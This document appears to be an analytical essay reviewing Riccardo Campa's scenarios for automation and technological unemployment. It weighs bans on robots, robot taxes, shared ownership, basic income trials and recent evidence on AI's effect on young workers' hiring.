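Owners can see the danger as well as anyone, but Campa explains that they don't hold back because each company wants few workers and low wages. If every company got its wish, none would have customers. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models this problem formally. Suppose a task costs 100 euros in wages and 30 with AI, so that a firm saves 70 by automating it. The displaced worker recovers 30% of the lost pay and used to spend half of all income on the industry's products, so the industry loses 35 euros in sales. If the industry has ten equal firms, the firm that automates bears only 3.50 of this loss and its rivals bear the rest. Each further task is harder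 to automate, so firms eventually stop. But on these figures, firms in a very competitive industry would automate twice as many tasks as would maximise their joint profits.

Owners' spending reduces the problem in this model. In the example, the problem disappears if owners spend at least half their profits on the industry's own products. This condition is hard to meet, partly because the model covers a single industry and treats money spent elsewhere as lost, although in the whole economy that money becomes sales for other industries. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that the damage would be greater with several industries, since layoffs in one reduce sales in all. They present their result as a vulnerability and don't claim that such a crisis is under way.

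Investors had the same argument in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported on an essay by Citrini Research and Alap Shah, written as a memo from June 2028, in which AI had displaced so many office workers that unemployment stood at 10.2% and share prices had fallen by 38%. Citadel Securities, a trading firm, replied that if total output rises, then consumption, investment, government spending or net exports must rise too. That is true by definition and rules out a boom in output without demand, but both could still fall together, as in the invented industry that shrinks to 50 units. Citadel Securities concedes that AI could cause a lasting contraction if wages fall and nothing else offsets the loss.

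In the United States, two supports for demand have so far made up for them: spending on data centres and equipment, and consumption by people whose shares have gained value. Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, and the Council on Foreign Relations both identify these two. Both supports depend heavily on hopes of future profits, so they could weaken quickly if investors were disappointed.

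Investment might also keep automation going without workers' money. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, work out when the savings of those who own machines and AI can pay for all further automation. Past that point, total wages can shrink while pay in the few remaining jobs rises. Their condition concerns finance and leaves open who would buy the consumer goods, but it suggests that automation wouldn't necessarily stop if workers became poor.

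Even if people keep buying, firms may meet the demand with more robots instead of more workers. D'Orlando, an economist at the University of Cassino, lists thirteen ways in which markets have replaced lost jobs, from cheaper goods to new industries. He argues that robots able to work alone could stop the most important of these from working. Firms would then increase production by adding machines, and people could compete only if wages fell below what they need to live on. This is a stronger argument for mass unemployment than the one about unsold goods, but it requires machines that can replace people in almost every task.

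### The planned end of robots

A government could try to prevent this by banning the machines. Campa thinks the idea attracts people on both the left and the right because it is simple. He argues that making a ban work would require increasingly drastic measures.

A country that bans AI and robots would have to compete with countries that don't. Its goods would be more expensive and lower in quality, so its companies would fail and unemployment would rise. To protect its companies, the country would leave the world market and tax imports. This would save jobs for a while, in a poor but self-sufficient economy. Smugglers would then bring in advanced foreign products, and the government would use the police or the army against them. Criminal gangs, or foreign governments that serve large corporations, would respond by stirring up rebellion. The country would also be technologically weak, so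 a stronger one could conquer it.

The remaining option is a worldwide ban. A few dissenting states could defeat it, so a world empire would have to enforce it. But Campa doubts that any state could stay dominant after giving up the most powerful technologies. Even if such an empire arose, perhaps through a world religion, it would have to suppress the knowledge as well as the machines by closing universities, burning books and imprisoning or killing scientists. Curious children might still rediscover the science, and police with obsolete weapons would face rebels with modern ones.

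The first step of the argument is weaker than it looks. Many jobs, such as driving taxis or waiting at tables, face little foreign competition, so a country could keep robots out of them without making its exports uncompetitive. Countries with few robots also export goods today, because low wages offset low productivity. A ban would probably make a country poorer, but it needn't put more people out of work. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas share part of Campa's worry, since they think that if one country taxed automation, the automation could move abroad. They suggest international agreements or border charges, like those in carbon policy, which are much milder than leaving the world market.

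A ban would require a world empire only if it covered all AI and the science behind it. States outlawed chemical weapons, for example, without closing their chemistry departments. Inspectors would find software hard to check, as with autonomous weapons, but developers train the largest AI models in data centres that are hard to conceal. Campa also claims that victories over technology are always temporary, because people want power and knowledge provides it. His example is Graeco-Roman civilisation, which Christianity overcame and which later revived. On that timescale, a temporary ban could last for centuries.

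Campa's 2014 statement that "no political agenda is currently contemplating a ban on artificial intelligence" is no longer true. In November 2026, Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* that nonprofits including Public Citizen had sued five AI companies in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. The nonprofits cite warnings by the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

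Members of the US Congress had also put forward three major proposals by early December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the publication Transformer. None of the three is law, but all would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and a draft called the SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

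These efforts make Campa's remark out of date, but they don't test his claim that a ban must fail. Their supporters want to stop or control the most advanced models for safety reasons, and would leave factory robots and existing AI in use. They don't clearly fit his typology, in which people either accept technological growth or reject it. Their motive also changes the reasoning about competition. A government that bans robots to save jobs gives up output that its rivals keep. A government that believes a model could escape human control has a reason not to build it even if rivals do, although a rival's model would still put it in danger.

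### The unplanned end of robots

Robots could also disappear from a country whose leaders wanted to keep them. Campa notes that nearly every party in Western parliaments favours growth, but thinks that incompetence, corruption or short-sightedness could lead to decline instead.

Austerity is one route to industrial decline. During the crisis that followed 2008, the European Union pressed its members to cut public spending and loosen labour laws. Campa follows the economist Robert Boyer, who argued that a boom in private credit had caused the crisis, so cutting public budgets treated the wrong cause. Boyer also denied that spending cuts generally stimulate growth, or that Greece and Portugal could copy Germany. Campa doesn't spell out how austerity removes robots, but the likely sequence is that public spending falls in a depression, firms lose customers and stop buying equipment, and some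 close their factories, along with the robots in them.

He says this was already happening in Italy. But in "Workers and Automata" he treats the loss of Italian manufacturing jobs as a sign of automation. The same decline can't show both that robots were taking over and that they were disappearing. Some factories may have automated while others closed, but job losses alone don't show in what proportion. Caselli and colleagues also found a growing share of robot operators, which is hard to reconcile with a country losing its robots.

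The other route begins when a government cuts working hours and taxes the robot industries to maintain people's incomes. Voters decide the level of tax, and they may set it so high that companies can't compete with untaxed rivals abroad. The companies then fail, and the population loses the income it was living on. Campa adds that a government without control of its central bank has to borrow on the markets like a private company, so it may be unable to rescue the companies.

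Suppose, in another invented example, that a company earns 100 euros before tax from a robot factory. It could keep 80 abroad, but moving would cost the equivalent of 10. It will therefore stay only if it keeps at least 70 at home, so the government can take up to 30. If the tax is 35, the company moves the factory and the government gets nothing. Moving may be easier for a factory with no human staff, since it doesn't need trained workers at the new site.

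Moravec foresaw the same danger but expected a milder result, in which communities that tax too heavily drive companies away and learn to ask for less. Some companies can move at lower cost than others, so a government would see the first ones leave before it lost them all. The collapse Campa describes would happen only if voters ignored that warning or companies did not return once taxes fell. Even then, the companies that left would still be using robots in another country.

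### Partial measures and mixed outcomes

The three scenarios are most useful for showing which conditions each outcome needs. They can't show how likely those conditions are, and they can't support the claim that automation destroys jobs, because Campa assumes it at the start. Adding mathematics doesn't remove this limit. For example, *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) takes the pace of automation as given and assumes that demand won't slump, so its results can't show whether automation would proceed at that pace or whether demand would hold up.

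Campa's choice between growth and degrowth also leaves out the speed of automation. If robots replace a tenth of jobs over forty years, many of the workers will retire in that time, but if it takes four years, most will need new work. *Technology, Unemployment & Policy Options* includes "slowing innovation and change" among its six groups of remedies. D'Orlando mentions taxes on robots and quotas for human employment, which would limit automation without banning it. In the example of the ten firms, a tax of 31.50 euros on each automated task would make every firm pay for the sales its rivals lose when it automates, so firms would still automate, but only as far as suited the industry as a whole.

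Campa doesn't expect any of his scenarios to occur everywhere in a pure form. He thinks an outcome between the worst and the best is more likely, varying between countries according to their political awareness, infrastructure and degree of democracy. This is sensible, but it makes the scenarios hard to prove wrong, because almost any mixture of outcomes would fit. He doesn't say how much of each condition would lead a country to a better or worse outcome.

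Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, explain more specifically how places with the same technology could diverge. In their model, a local firm that keeps its staff earns more from each customer but has to pay those workers even when business is slow. Keeping staff is worthwhile if most firms do it, because their wages then support enough customers. If most firms automate instead, the local market becomes too small and the rest automate too. Lower wages make staff cheaper but also reduce spending, so they don't always reverse the decline. Within a certain range of conditions, the result depends on what firms expect one another to do, which provides a mechanism for Campa's point about self-fulfilling forecasts. The risk of decline is greatest where the firms' owners and the AI supplier spend their income elsewhere, and it is smaller if displaced workers soon find similarly paid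 work nearby.

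## Campa's case for a basic income and shared ownership of robots

Campa prefers the planned end of work, a future in which a country keeps its robots and gives every citizen part of the income the robots generate. Campa (2017), in *Automation, Education, Unemployment*, admits that "end of work" is an exaggeration. He expects salaried jobs to gradually disappear while people run small businesses to supplement the income they receive as citizens.

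### Taxes or shares

Campa draws on Moravec for two ways to fund a basic income. In the first, the government taxes the robot companies and pays everyone from the proceeds. James Albus, who headed the automation division of the US National Bureau of Standards, suggested the second in the early 1980s. Trusts would own the automated industries, and every citizen would own stock in the trusts. Anyone who squandered the stock could work for other people, but most people would live on their dividends.

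A tax-funded basic income and shared ownership differ most when profits fall. Suppose robot companies earn 100 euros a month per citizen, and voters set a tax-funded income of 60. If earnings drop to 50, the government owes more than the companies earn. Under Albus's plan, citizens own the companies, so their payment would fall from 100 euros to 50 and they couldn't vote for a dividend the companies hadn't earned. In 2014 Campa therefore built his preferred scenario on shares, and thought people would come to care more about electing good managers than good members of parliament.

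The drawback is that people's incomes would fall in every slump. Campa also doesn't explain how the trusts would get the stock. Buying it at market price would be very expensive, and taking it without payment would drive investors away long before robots did most of the work. If citizens can sell their stock, as the remark about squandering implies, ownership could become concentrated again within a generation.

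Moravec doesn't separate the two methods. In the passage Campa quotes in support of share ownership, Moravec praises Albus, then describes a government that taxes robot companies and pays out the money as pensions, lowering the retirement age until it reaches birth. Campa's own scheme has a similar problem. He defines the planned end of work partly by citizens' ownership of the robot industries, but in his conclusion he also allows a "social democratic" version that relies on taxes and leaves ownership unchanged.

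A value-added tax might avoid some of the danger Campa saw, because countries normally charge it where people buy goods, and a company can't escape it by moving its factory. In *Are Technological Unemployment and a Basic Income Guarantee Inevitable or Desirable?*, the introduction to the journal issue containing Campa's two articles, Hughes (2014) reports that another contributor, Mark Walker, proposes paying for a basic income with this tax. Suppose one person spends 500 euros a month and another spends 2,000. A 20% tax raises 100 euros from the first and 400 from the second. Splitting the revenue equally gives each of them 250 euros, so the first gains 150 and the second loses 150. But rich people who save most of their income would pay little until they spent it.

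### A partly closed economy

Campa's own, more drastic answer to capital flight is for countries to withdraw from the world market one by one. He expects countries to begin by shortening working hours without cutting pay, and companies to respond by threatening to leave. Countries would then withdraw because the world economy has no government to settle such conflicts between companies and workers, as national governments used to do. Campa had argued that isolation would ruin a country without robots, but he thinks a "hyper-technological semi-autarchic state" could manage it if it had enough energy and its own scientists. Once other countries had adopted the same remedy, they could all reopen their borders.

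Campa thinks companies would lose their strongest threat, because a company with hardly any staff can't threaten mass layoffs. He adds that a company that left would have to move somewhere with high unemployment and crime. But in this scenario the whole population lives on the companies' profits, so a threat to take the profits abroad is at least as serious as a threat to cut jobs. Few countries could meet his conditions. Italy, his main case, imports most of its energy and, by his own account, much of its digital technology.

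### Why anyone would still work

Campa says some people would remain "irreplaceable" because someone has to supervise the machines, and passengers in a driverless plane will want to believe that a human is in control. He considers two ways to get this work done while everyone else is paid to enjoy themselves. One is to pay these workers a salary on top of the citizen's income, which would also give them higher status. The other is compulsory civil or military service, with every citizen doing a few hours of supervision a week.

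Paying supervisors an extra salary is easier to defend than compulsory service. If everyone receives 800 euros a month and a supervisor's job pays 1,500, the supervisor keeps the 800 and has 2,300 before tax. Compulsory service would spread the work more evenly, but a few hours a week won't teach most people to supervise surgery or a power grid. It also fits badly with Campa's promise of humans "truly liberated from obligatory work". If people who refused to serve lost their payments, the payments would be conditional and therefore no longer a basic income.

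In 2017 Campa gave another reason for service. The nineteenth-century writer Ippolito Nievo imagined a society in which robots do all the jobs and people spend their time on drugs and on sex with beautiful robots. Campa thinks people have a right to enjoy themselves, but he worries that hostile neighbours could take advantage of such a society. He suggests permanent civic and military training, as in Switzerland, partly to maintain a sense of community.

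### Who has a claim to the gains from science

Campa's moral argument is based on a principle he calls epistemic communalism, which holds that science and technology are collective products, so everyone has a claim to their benefits. He gives the example of a Japanese company's quantum computer, which nobody could have conceived without the ideas of Democritus, Galileo and Leibniz. He adds that governments often pay for research out of taxes, and argues that it would be unfair to tax workers for research that ends in "their own social marginalization".

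A robot company clearly owes most of its knowledge to other people. But its use of Galileo's physics doesn't leave less for anyone else, and it usually adds some work of its own. The debt to the past may justify taxing part of the profit, but it doesn't determine how much. Taxpayers have a more definite claim when they have funded the research, since this makes them something like investors. A government could honour that claim by charging royalties on the research and spending the money on hospitals rather than on a basic income. And if the unfairness lies in what happens to displaced workers, the remedy would be to compensate them, but not a surgeon who keeps her job.

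The principle also applies across national borders, whereas the basic income Campa proposes goes to the citizens of each country. If Democritus's ideas belong to humanity, the company owes as much to people in Kenya as to people in Japan.

Campa could get closer to a basic income by adding that nobody can work out how much each past thinker contributed or who should inherit the credit. Equal shares would then be the least arbitrary rule. Thomas Paine argued similarly about natural resources, and Hughes notes that Paine wanted citizens to receive grants representing their share. This reasoning supports an equal payment with no work requirement. But the payment would depend on what the inheritance is worth, and might be too small to live on. Epistemic communalism therefore fits Albus's variable dividend better than a guaranteed minimum, which Campa would have to justify on other grounds, such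 as need.

### Did medieval peasants work less?

Campa argues that the planned end of work isn't utopian, since people once worked much less than they do now. He relies on the sociologist Juliet Schor, who cites estimates that peasant families in the thirteenth century spent no more than 150 days a year on their land, servile labourers in fourteenth-century England worked 175 days, and miners who also farmed worked 180.

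The 150-day figure is the weakest. It comes from an unpublished 1986 paper by the economic historian Gregory Clark, who later abandoned it and now thinks the true number was closer to 300. Other historians still find short working years in England after the Black Death, when labour was scarce and well paid, so Schor may be right about some periods. But besides working on the land, peasant families had to feed animals every day, spin, cook and gather fuel. A full-time employee today with weekends, five weeks of holiday and ten public holidays works about 225 days.

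The halving of working hours that Campa credits to unions and governments is better evidence than the peasants that a richer society can work less, so his argument doesn't really depend on that example.

Campa also quotes the anthropologist David Graeber, who believed that the ruling class keeps people busy in pointless jobs because a population with free time is dangerous. This view fits poorly with the rest of Campa's argument. If employers create jobs they don't need, automation may not cause much unemployment, and Campa assumes elsewhere that every company wants as few workers as possible.

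### From a mixed future to a plausible basic income

In 2014 Campa warned that voters might tax robot companies until they failed, and he expected most countries to end up between his best and worst scenarios. In 2017 he called the planned end of work the most plausible and most desirable of the four scenarios, and wrote that if capitalism was at risk of collapse, probably nothing but a basic income could rescue it.

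The two forecasts are compatible, because one scenario can be more likely than each of the other three and still less likely than a mixture of scenarios. Campa's change in policy is harder to explain. He now recommends the tax-funded version, describes Albus's shares as a more radical alternative, and doesn't return to the problem of ruinous taxes.

His evidence is that governments in Finland, Switzerland, the Netherlands, France and the United Kingdom were considering a basic income. Some of this evidence was weak even at the time. His British example is an early day motion, which lets members of parliament record an opinion and rarely leads to a debate. In Switzerland, the government opposed the idea, and about 77% of voters rejected it in June 2016, before the article appeared.

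Finland ran its experiment in 2017 and 2018. The social insurance institution, Kela, paid 560 euros a month to 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people, who kept the money if they found work. Campa had written that Finland would extend the scheme to all citizens if it succeeded, but the government let it end on schedule. In the year from November 2017, recipients worked an average of 78 days, about six more than the comparison group. New rules for unemployed people introduced during that year affected the two groups differently, so the payment may not explain all of the gap. Recipients also reported being more satisfied with their lives, though most people in both groups didn't answer the survey.

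Campa's Italian example was the Five Star Movement, then in opposition. It entered government in 2018 and introduced a "reddito di cittadinanza" the next year. The name means "citizen's income", which is Campa's own term, but the payment was conditional. It went only to poor households, with a maximum of 780 euros a month for a single person who rented, and recipients who could work had to look for a job and accept suitable offers. Giorgia Meloni's government abolished it from January 2024. The main replacement covers poor households with children, disabled members or people over sixty, while other poor adults can get a smaller payment for a limited time if they take part in training.

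Later trials have been more generous or lasted longer. In Texas and Illinois, the non-profit OpenResearch paid 1,000 low-income adults $1,000 a month for three years and gave a comparison group $50 a month. Those who received the larger sum worked one to two hours less a week. In Germany, 122 people received 1,200 euros a month for three years and didn't reduce their hours.

The longest trial is in Kenya, where the charity GiveDirectly is paying every adult in 44 villages about 75 US cents a day for twelve years. After two years, people weren't working less overall, but they had moved from wage labour into their own businesses. This is what Campa predicts, although a poor farming village is very different from an automated economy.

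These results are evidence against the fear that people will stop working. They can't show whether a country could afford the payments, since the money came from outside the group that received it. The recipients also lived where jobs still existed, so the results can't show how people would live on a basic income if there were hardly any jobs.

### Graduates, young workers and what schools should teach

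Campa wrote the 2017 article mainly as a reply to *Disruptive Technologies*, a 2013 report by the McKinsey Global Institute. McKinsey estimated that by 2025 software could do as much knowledge work as 110 to 140 million full-time workers. It expected new jobs for the experts who build and maintain the technology, and recommended more teaching of mathematics, science and engineering. Campa objects that the software would replace people trained in those very subjects.

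Campa still wants schools to teach science, so that citizens understand where their income comes from and can prevent misuse of the machines. But he would give more room to critical thinking, the arts, philosophy and social sensitivity. He points out that people still buy tickets to watch drummers, even though a drum machine keeps better time. He also expects more demand for social workers, because lonely or depressed patients need other people.

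This may well be true, but it is close to the compensation theory that he criticises McKinsey for trusting. If people will always pay for human performers and carers, some displaced workers can find jobs in those fields. The drummer example doesn't show how many. Care is more likely to employ large numbers, because a carer can look after only a handful of people, while a few musicians can entertain millions.

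In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) provided evidence about the workers Campa was worried about. They used American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month and ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do. Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. The number in the exposed occupations was then about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%.

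Most of the gap came from firms hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals. It was concentrated in jobs where people use AI to replace tasks, and among young workers who rely on codified knowledge, which textbooks can teach. Employment of experienced workers grew faster in jobs that depend on tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice. This supports Campa's doubt that more technical schooling will protect graduates. But it suggests that work experience would help them more than studying the arts, and that experience is hard to get if firms stop hiring beginners.

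Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they allow for the education each occupation requires. That could mean something else was hurting graduate jobs, or that AI harms young workers by doing what graduates learn to do. Some of the gap also appeared before ChatGPT, and it is larger in their sample than in national surveys.

In France, too, permanent hiring of young people fell more in occupations exposed to AI after late 2022, according to *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop at 75,000 contracts a year. But fewer contracts were also ending, and total staff did not clearly differ at firms that used AI heavily.

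The Canadian evidence is less favourable to Campa. Statistics Canada found little evidence that AI caused a fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Hiring had also dropped in jobs with little exposure to AI, Head Topics reported in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. Another Statistics Canada study, Mehdi and Frenette's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), found that employment generally grew between late 2022 and the end of 2025, regardless of exposure to AI. Growth was weaker for people without a bachelor's degree than for those with one, as Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce* notes. However, the Bank of Canada reports that unemployed people from highly exposed occupations are finding it increasingly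 hard to get work.

Campa was right to reject the idea that only unskilled workers need worry. The damage so far looks much narrower than the mass displacement he feared, and falls mainly on people trying to get their first job. A basic income would help them pay the rent but wouldn't give them the experience they lack.

### Full employment, guaranteed jobs and shorter hours

James Hughes, a sociologist at the IEET, goes further than Campa and considers both widespread technological unemployment and some form of basic income inevitable. He thinks job schemes and legal protection for workers can only delay the losses. He expects voters to eventually tire of paying to protect human workers if machines do the same job better and more cheaply, and their advantage doubles every two years. He also predicts that left and right will unite behind a basic income at first, then split once they see how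 much property the state would have to take to fund a decent one. The American figures don't yet show the widespread job losses he assumes.

In a 2018 post for LSE Blogs, the legal scholar Ewan McGaughey rejects that assumption and blames unemployment on owners who hoard money instead of investing it. His main evidence is Britain after the Second World War. When the war ended, 42% of workers lost their jobs in the forces and munitions factories, but the government committed itself to full employment, and unemployment stayed between 1.2% and 2.7% until 1971. This shows that an economy can absorb a huge loss of jobs when it still needs people, but it is less reassuring if machines could also do the new jobs.

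McGaughey prefers strong unions, votes for workers in how companies are run, and fair wages, and he speaks well of an American job guarantee at $10 an hour. He fears that a basic income would subsidise employers who pay too little, which could happen if people accepted lower wages because they already had some money. But the payment continues when someone quits, so it also makes bad jobs easier to refuse, as Campa expects. McGaughey himself writes that social security raises workers' bargaining power because they are no longer desperate for a job.

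*Technology, Unemployment & Policy Options*, from the same 2014 journal issue, also considers job sharing, longer holidays and a shorter working week. Shorter hours would spread the remaining work among more people, but they make automation more attractive if weekly pay stays the same. For a worker paid 800 euros a week, cutting the week from 40 hours to 32 raises the hourly cost from 20 euros to 25.

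The same article says that a basic income would have a "corrosive effect on the social fabric" and wouldn't give people a purpose. Campa replies in effect that people also work to make friends, learn things and gain status, so they would keep working without having to. Many probably would, but some people get these benefits only because a job obliges them to turn up. Campa's proposal for compulsory service suggests that he too isn't entirely sure such people would work by choice.
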